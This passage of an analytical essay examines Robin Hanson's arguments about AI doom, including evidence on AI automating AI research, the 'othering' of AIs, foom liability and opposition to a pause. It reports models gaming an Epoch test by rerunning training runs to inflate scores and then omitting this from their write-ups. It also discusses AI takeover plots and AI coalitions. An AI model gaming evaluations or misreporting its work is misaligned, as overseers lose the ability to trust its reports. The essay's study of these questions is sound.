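Hanson also accepts some outcomes that others would count as doom. In Quillette he wrote that AIs might gradually come to own more of the world's wealth because they were more patient or more productive, and that humans might live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilisation. He considers this future plausible, so his figure of under 1% for doom can't include it. Critics who count permanent disempowerment as doom would include it, so they and Hanson disagree partly about which futures are bad.

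The Quillette essay adds that ems might remain cheaper than other AIs for many important tasks. Hanson thinks this should calm people who regard ems as human, as he does.

Hanson made his case to a wider audience in the Bankless interview *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023), which the podcast presented as a sequel to its grim interview with Yudkowsky. He has since had more than three years of new evidence to compare with his argument.

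### How close the rivals are

Foom requires one project to get far ahead, and by late 2026 none had done so in public. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index of AI abilities kept by the research group Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model did about as well as the best closed ones had six or seven months earlier.

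The race looked just as close on everyday work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, with an average score of 65%.

This is what Hanson expected. But these rankings cover only released models, and companies can keep better ones to themselves. The lags are also measured in months of progress at today's pace. If a leading company's AIs made its research ten times faster, a three-month lead would grow to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Whether rivals stayed close would then depend on how soon they got the same speed-up.

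### Can AI invent better AI?

Hanson's critics expect that speed-up to come from AI that improves AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can do this on their own. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method humans had recently developed, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

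On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown, and they thought Sol had achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had apparently memorised the paper describing it. So the models had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

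Evidence from one method is limited, but a different kind of study had a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors judged the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

Both studies count against the idea that models in use in 2026 could already foom by themselves. They are weaker evidence about models a year or two later, because models are improving quickly. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the length of tasks that models complete about half the time, measured in human working time. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, a 1,440-fold increase, or a doubling every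 four or five months. Owen and Bye also called progress exceptionally fast.

AI already speeds up much of the work at AI companies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), agents write and run code and carry out experiments, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. This is a self-improvement loop of sorts, but it runs through several competing companies and their staff. That is closer to Hanson's picture of a whole economy improving itself than to one system racing ahead, though the resemblance would weaken if people were no longer involved.

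### What testing catches

The same Epoch test bears on Hanson's confidence in monitoring. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. The researchers caught the problem, but they had to examine the work closely instead of trusting the reports.

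Measuring what models can do has also become difficult. METR (2026) said in June that it did not regard any of its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Hanson might approve of using the trend, but it can't easily replace testing if the danger is a break in that trend. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure. AISI warns that faster AI research could outpace both measurement and the development of safeguards. If that happened, Hanson's decade would contain less useful testing time than it seems to.

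## Hanson's charge that people "other" AIs, and the policies he favours

Hanson says many thoughtful people disagree with him about AI risk because they "other" AIs, that is, they treat AIs as an alien group and so assume the worst about their motives and unity. He made this argument most fully in May 2023, after a series of recorded conversations about AI risk.

### The 2023 conversations

A forecasting exercise helped prompt the conversations. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked AI experts, and "superforecasters" with strong records in prediction, how likely AI was to leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median expert said 3.9% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Hanson quoted these figures in his 11 May post *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, taking them from a news story published before the study. He had also heard a rumour that the two groups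 discussed nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon dioxide, and that AI was the only topic on which they still differed so much after long discussion.

This matched his own experience of people talking past each other, so he invited many of them to talk. The post lists fourteen conversations, with guests including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. Hanson kept adding to the list, and *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* dates one conversation, "AIs will be our kids, not our killers", to August.

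Hanson heard a great variety of opinions, and thought the best explanation for them was how partial people feel towards humans over AIs. People who favour their own race or nation tend to think worse of outsiders' motives and to see outsiders as all alike. He saw the same pattern with AIs, as those most partial to humans also tended to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together, and to put a lower moral value on AIs' experiences. He took this clustering of opinions as evidence for his explanation, because he thought it would otherwise be puzzling.

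This isn't very puzzling, though, because one belief about training can explain it. Someone who believes that training gives an AI goals picked almost at random from a vast range will expect AIs to be strange, to deceive people when it helps, and to build a future with little value, even without any prior dislike of machines. Hanson grants that seeing differences can cause othering as well as the reverse. He also judged the clustering by impression. A better test would measure partiality separately and check whether it predicts worry among people who hold the same factual beliefs.

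Hanson was still making the charge in September 2026, when he opened a post called *Don't Other AIs* by asking the AI model Grok 4.6 to summarise how humans usually other one another.

### AIs as descendants

Hanson calls the fear a bias because he thinks people accept much the same prospects when the successors are human. Human values have changed enormously through history, and he thinks reason only modestly influenced how they changed. He expects them to change faster in future even without AI, partly because technologies such as genetic engineering will offer new ways to change people. Our human descendants would also grow richer and push older generations out of power, and they might do so violently, after hiding their intentions. Two weeks after the synthesis, in *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, Hanson asked readers to picture a future in which people somehow permanently prevent any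 AI that might take control.

Hanson expects early AIs to be fairly familiar, because companies will build them to fill roles shaped for humans. They should therefore share many human values, habits and styles of thought. He expects their values to drift along with ours while AIs remain a minority of the economy. Later their values will drift with less human influence, but AIs will keep many legacies from us. He thinks our AIs will differ from an alien civilisation's AIs as much as we now differ from those aliens' biological ancestors. He also thinks law and competition would restrain AIs as they do humans.

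Hanson sees AI as civilisation expanding into "mind-space", much as it might expand into the solar system, and he sees no strong reason to favour minds that remain like ours. He suspects that we evolved loyalty to particular kinds of group, and that we wrongly extend this into hostility towards whatever feels most different. He adds that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of unusual styles of thought, but that this doesn't obviously make him wrong.

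The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs trained to fit the human economy will have values like ours. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that laws will still protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power. LLMs give Hanson some support on the first point, because they learn from human writing and pick up many human habits, but a system can sound human and do a human job without sharing human values.

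Hanson's charge that people "other" AIs combines three claims, about why people worry, whether AIs will unite, and whether it can be acceptable for AIs to replace humans. These claims affect the case for doom very differently.

### Is the fear a bias?

If Hanson is right about the psychology, that would be a reason to trust worried people's gut estimates less, but their arguments would be no weaker. The same caution would apply to Hanson, since unusual tolerance could make someone underestimate a danger.

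Some fears of the different are also reasonable. Carlsmith imagines Bob, who differs from you in that he likes to murder. If Bob is gaining power, it makes sense to fear him and try to control him. Carlsmith agrees that people have a long history of mistaking difference for danger, but he points out that ethics has to draw lines somewhere, or we couldn't explain why it is fine to own a laptop and not a slave. He also rejects the idea that people who worry about AI are prejudiced against silicon, since Yudkowsky and people who think like him are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel.

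### Would AIs unite?

One reader of Carlsmith's essay said it missed part of Hanson's case, that AIs won't form a natural coalition against humans. The reader argued that smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight, but they never try, because they don't think of themselves as one group and their interests differ. An AI planning a violent takeover would have to tell other AIs, and any of them might expose it. An AI trained to catch deception would have no particular reason to side with the deceivers just because they were AIs too.

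This gives less protection the more alike the AIs are. Suppose a plot needs twenty recruits, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, and with a hundred recruits it falls below 1%. But if all the recruits are copies of one model and respond to the same request in the same way, the chance stays at 95% however many there are. The argument is much stronger for a world with many different AIs than for a single company running a million copies of its best one.

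Another reader replied that the argument assumes many AIs are reliably aligned, and that otherwise humans might do just as badly among divided AIs. Hanson accepted in Quillette that disunity doesn't rule out violence, since many AIs and their allies might band together to seize property, and most humans might then die. Still, if true, the argument would do more than any other claim to lower the probability of doom, because many takeover stories treat all AIs as a single agent.

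He also discussed a milder revolt, in which AIs only free themselves. AIs are easy to copy, so he expects competition to push their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them. Owning them as slaves would then be worth little, and humans could live well by owning other things. He advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it, and he thinks the main danger is that people will be too afraid to free AIs.

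### Is replacement acceptable?

Hanson's moral claim changes which outcomes count as doom, but not how likely they are. In its 2026 interview, Info-Tech Research Group presented him as believing that AIs are our descendants and that their replacing us may be part of civilisation's natural evolution. Someone who agrees will be much less troubled by a peaceful handover but has just as much reason to fear a massacre. Hanson answered that fear with a prediction in a 2026 post, *this time is always different*, accepting that AI descendants might kill their ancestors but calling this "hardly something to expect". When a reader objected that evolution is full of such cases, the reply, apparently Hanson's, was that to expect something means giving it a chance above 50%. By that standard, a 30% chance of extinction would also be hardly something to expect, so the remark reassures only people who already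 share his low estimate.

Carlsmith's best objection is to how Hanson uses value drift. If human values will drift until our descendants create a world that we would find worthless even after full reflection, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control that drift, and no new reason to relax about AI. Hanson often points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. Carlsmith answers that everybody is glad of whatever process produced their values, and that even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. The better test is whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood us. Perhaps Aristotle, after a long talk, would agree that slavery is wrong. But Hanson can't use that answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change in values. Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling future minds, and thinks people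 who work on alignment should take it seriously.

Hanson has become more worried about cultural drift. In 2026 he wrote that the world is going bad because of too many big cultural changes. If he is right, the claim that AIs will change civilisation no more than our grandchildren would have is less reassuring.

AIs may also lack values or experience. A reader of the synthesis suggested that many worriers expect AIs to have no values at all, rather than different ones, and to optimise mindlessly. The reader asked whether a world of automated factories building self-driving cars, with no humans left, would be a good future. Hanson treats doubts about AI experience mostly as another sign of partiality. In Quillette he declined to guess when AIs might become conscious, because it wouldn't much affect his analysis. That is true of his analysis of wages and law, but his moral claim depends heavily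 on whether AIs could experience the future they inherit.

Even happy AIs wouldn't satisfy every critic. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

### Foom liability

Hanson looks for measures that would help a lot if the danger is large and do little harm if it is small, because he doesn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. In *Foom Liability* he reasoned that for every AI that explodes in power and kills everyone, there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If companies had to pay heavily for near misses, they would work to avoid the worst case as well.

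He would make the liability strict, so that victims needn't prove carelessness, as the law already does for dynamite and pet tigers. Companies would have to carry insurance, in case the damages exceeded their wealth. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F<sup>N</sup>

where H is the harm to the victims, and M (above 0) and F (above 1) are numbers for lawmakers to choose. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

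- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

The choice of F matters enormously. Suppose the harm is $10 million and M is $1 million:

| Conditions present | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 3 |
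|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22 million | $33 million |
| 4 | $176 million | $891 million |
| 8 | $2.8 billion | $72 billion |

Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has a related plan to change the law so that people could sue AI companies over nearly catastrophic disasters. He compares it with Hanson's in *Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP.

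A supporter on the forum LessWrong, in a post also called *foom liability*, assumed an international agreement and estimated a 55% chance of a leaky ban, in which companies find ways round the insurance rule. The writer gave a 20% chance that the rule would have little effect and a 10% chance of the hoped-for result, a delay of a year or two with more safety research. Overall, the writer guessed at a 5% chance of an important safety benefit and thought this a great deal given the stakes.

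A gap in the scheme came up in the discussion below that post. Hanson had clarified that somebody must be hurt before anyone owes damages. The LessWrong writer imagined an AI that gains apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before people shut it down, with no clear harm to innocent people, and thought a penalty of around $10 billion would be appropriate. Under Hanson's rule, the company might owe nothing. The scheme also works only if near misses come first, because nobody will be left to sue if the first AI to attempt a takeover succeeds.

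### Insurance against mass job loss

Hanson calls robots-took-most-jobs insurance the most obviously helpful response to advanced AI. It pays out if machines suddenly take most human jobs. *Robots took most jobs insurance* suggests defining this as labour force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years.

The money comes from a share in a global fund of stocks, bonds and property, so no insurance company has to promise it. Someone buys the share and splits it into two tickets. The first becomes the whole share if the event happens by a set date; otherwise the second does. Workers buy the first and investors the second. If a share costs $100 and traders put the chance of the event at 5%, the worker's ticket should cost about $5 and the investor's about $95. Hanson prefers a global fund to local taxes because the new AI wealth might end up in a few places far from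 the people who lost their jobs.

He also wants the prices to serve as a warning, since the price of the worker's ticket as a fraction of the share price should indicate how likely the event is. This fraction overstates the probability if AI makes the fund more valuable. If the event has a 5% chance but would quadruple the fund's value, the worker's ticket would cost about 17% of the share price.

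Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. But that covers only one year's pay. Covering twenty years would cost about $6,000 a year, a fifth of the wage, unless the fund grew very fast after the event, as it might well do in the fast-growing economy Hanson expects. Mowshowitz complained that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson answered that the more people are insured, the less damage there will be.

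His remaining proposal is to require companies to train AI inside secure operating systems. He lists it among "cheap robust policies" without explaining it further. Secure systems would presumably make it harder for a model to escape or interfere with other systems during training, but wouldn't restrain a model after its release.

### Why he opposes a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A survey of 20,810 American adults found that 69% supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Hanson opposed the proposed pause, which he described in Quillette as a moratorium on "AI research progress". That is broader than what the letter asked for. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains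 that other AI research could continue.

Hanson thought it was far too early for strong regulation, because many unlikely things would have to happen together for AI to kill everyone soon. He also feared that a pause would not end. He argued that regulation inspired by nuclear nightmares has kept nuclear power from most of its potential for seventy years. He also argued that a worldwide slowdown might need dangerous amounts of central control.

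Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, supported the letter but expected a six-month pause to make little difference to the pace of progress. He valued it as practice, because laboratories that had cooperated once would find it easier to do so again. But he shared part of Hanson's worry, because the letter also said that people should develop powerful AI only once they were confident its effects would be positive, which he thought came close to a ban. The letter also called for liability for harm that AI causes, which Hanson wanted too.

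In *this time is always different*, Hanson answered people who were still calling for a pause. He wrote that opponents of big changes have often managed to block them in some region for a time, and that on average this has gone badly for the region. He therefore wants concrete reasons to think that AI is unusually dangerous compared with those earlier changes. One reader replied that regions which blocked a change could see what they were missing, because other regions went ahead. A worldwide pause would offer no such comparison. This makes the history Hanson cites weaker evidence of how much harm a global pause would do, but it also gives some support to his fear that a pause would last, because nobody could point to a country that had carried on safely.
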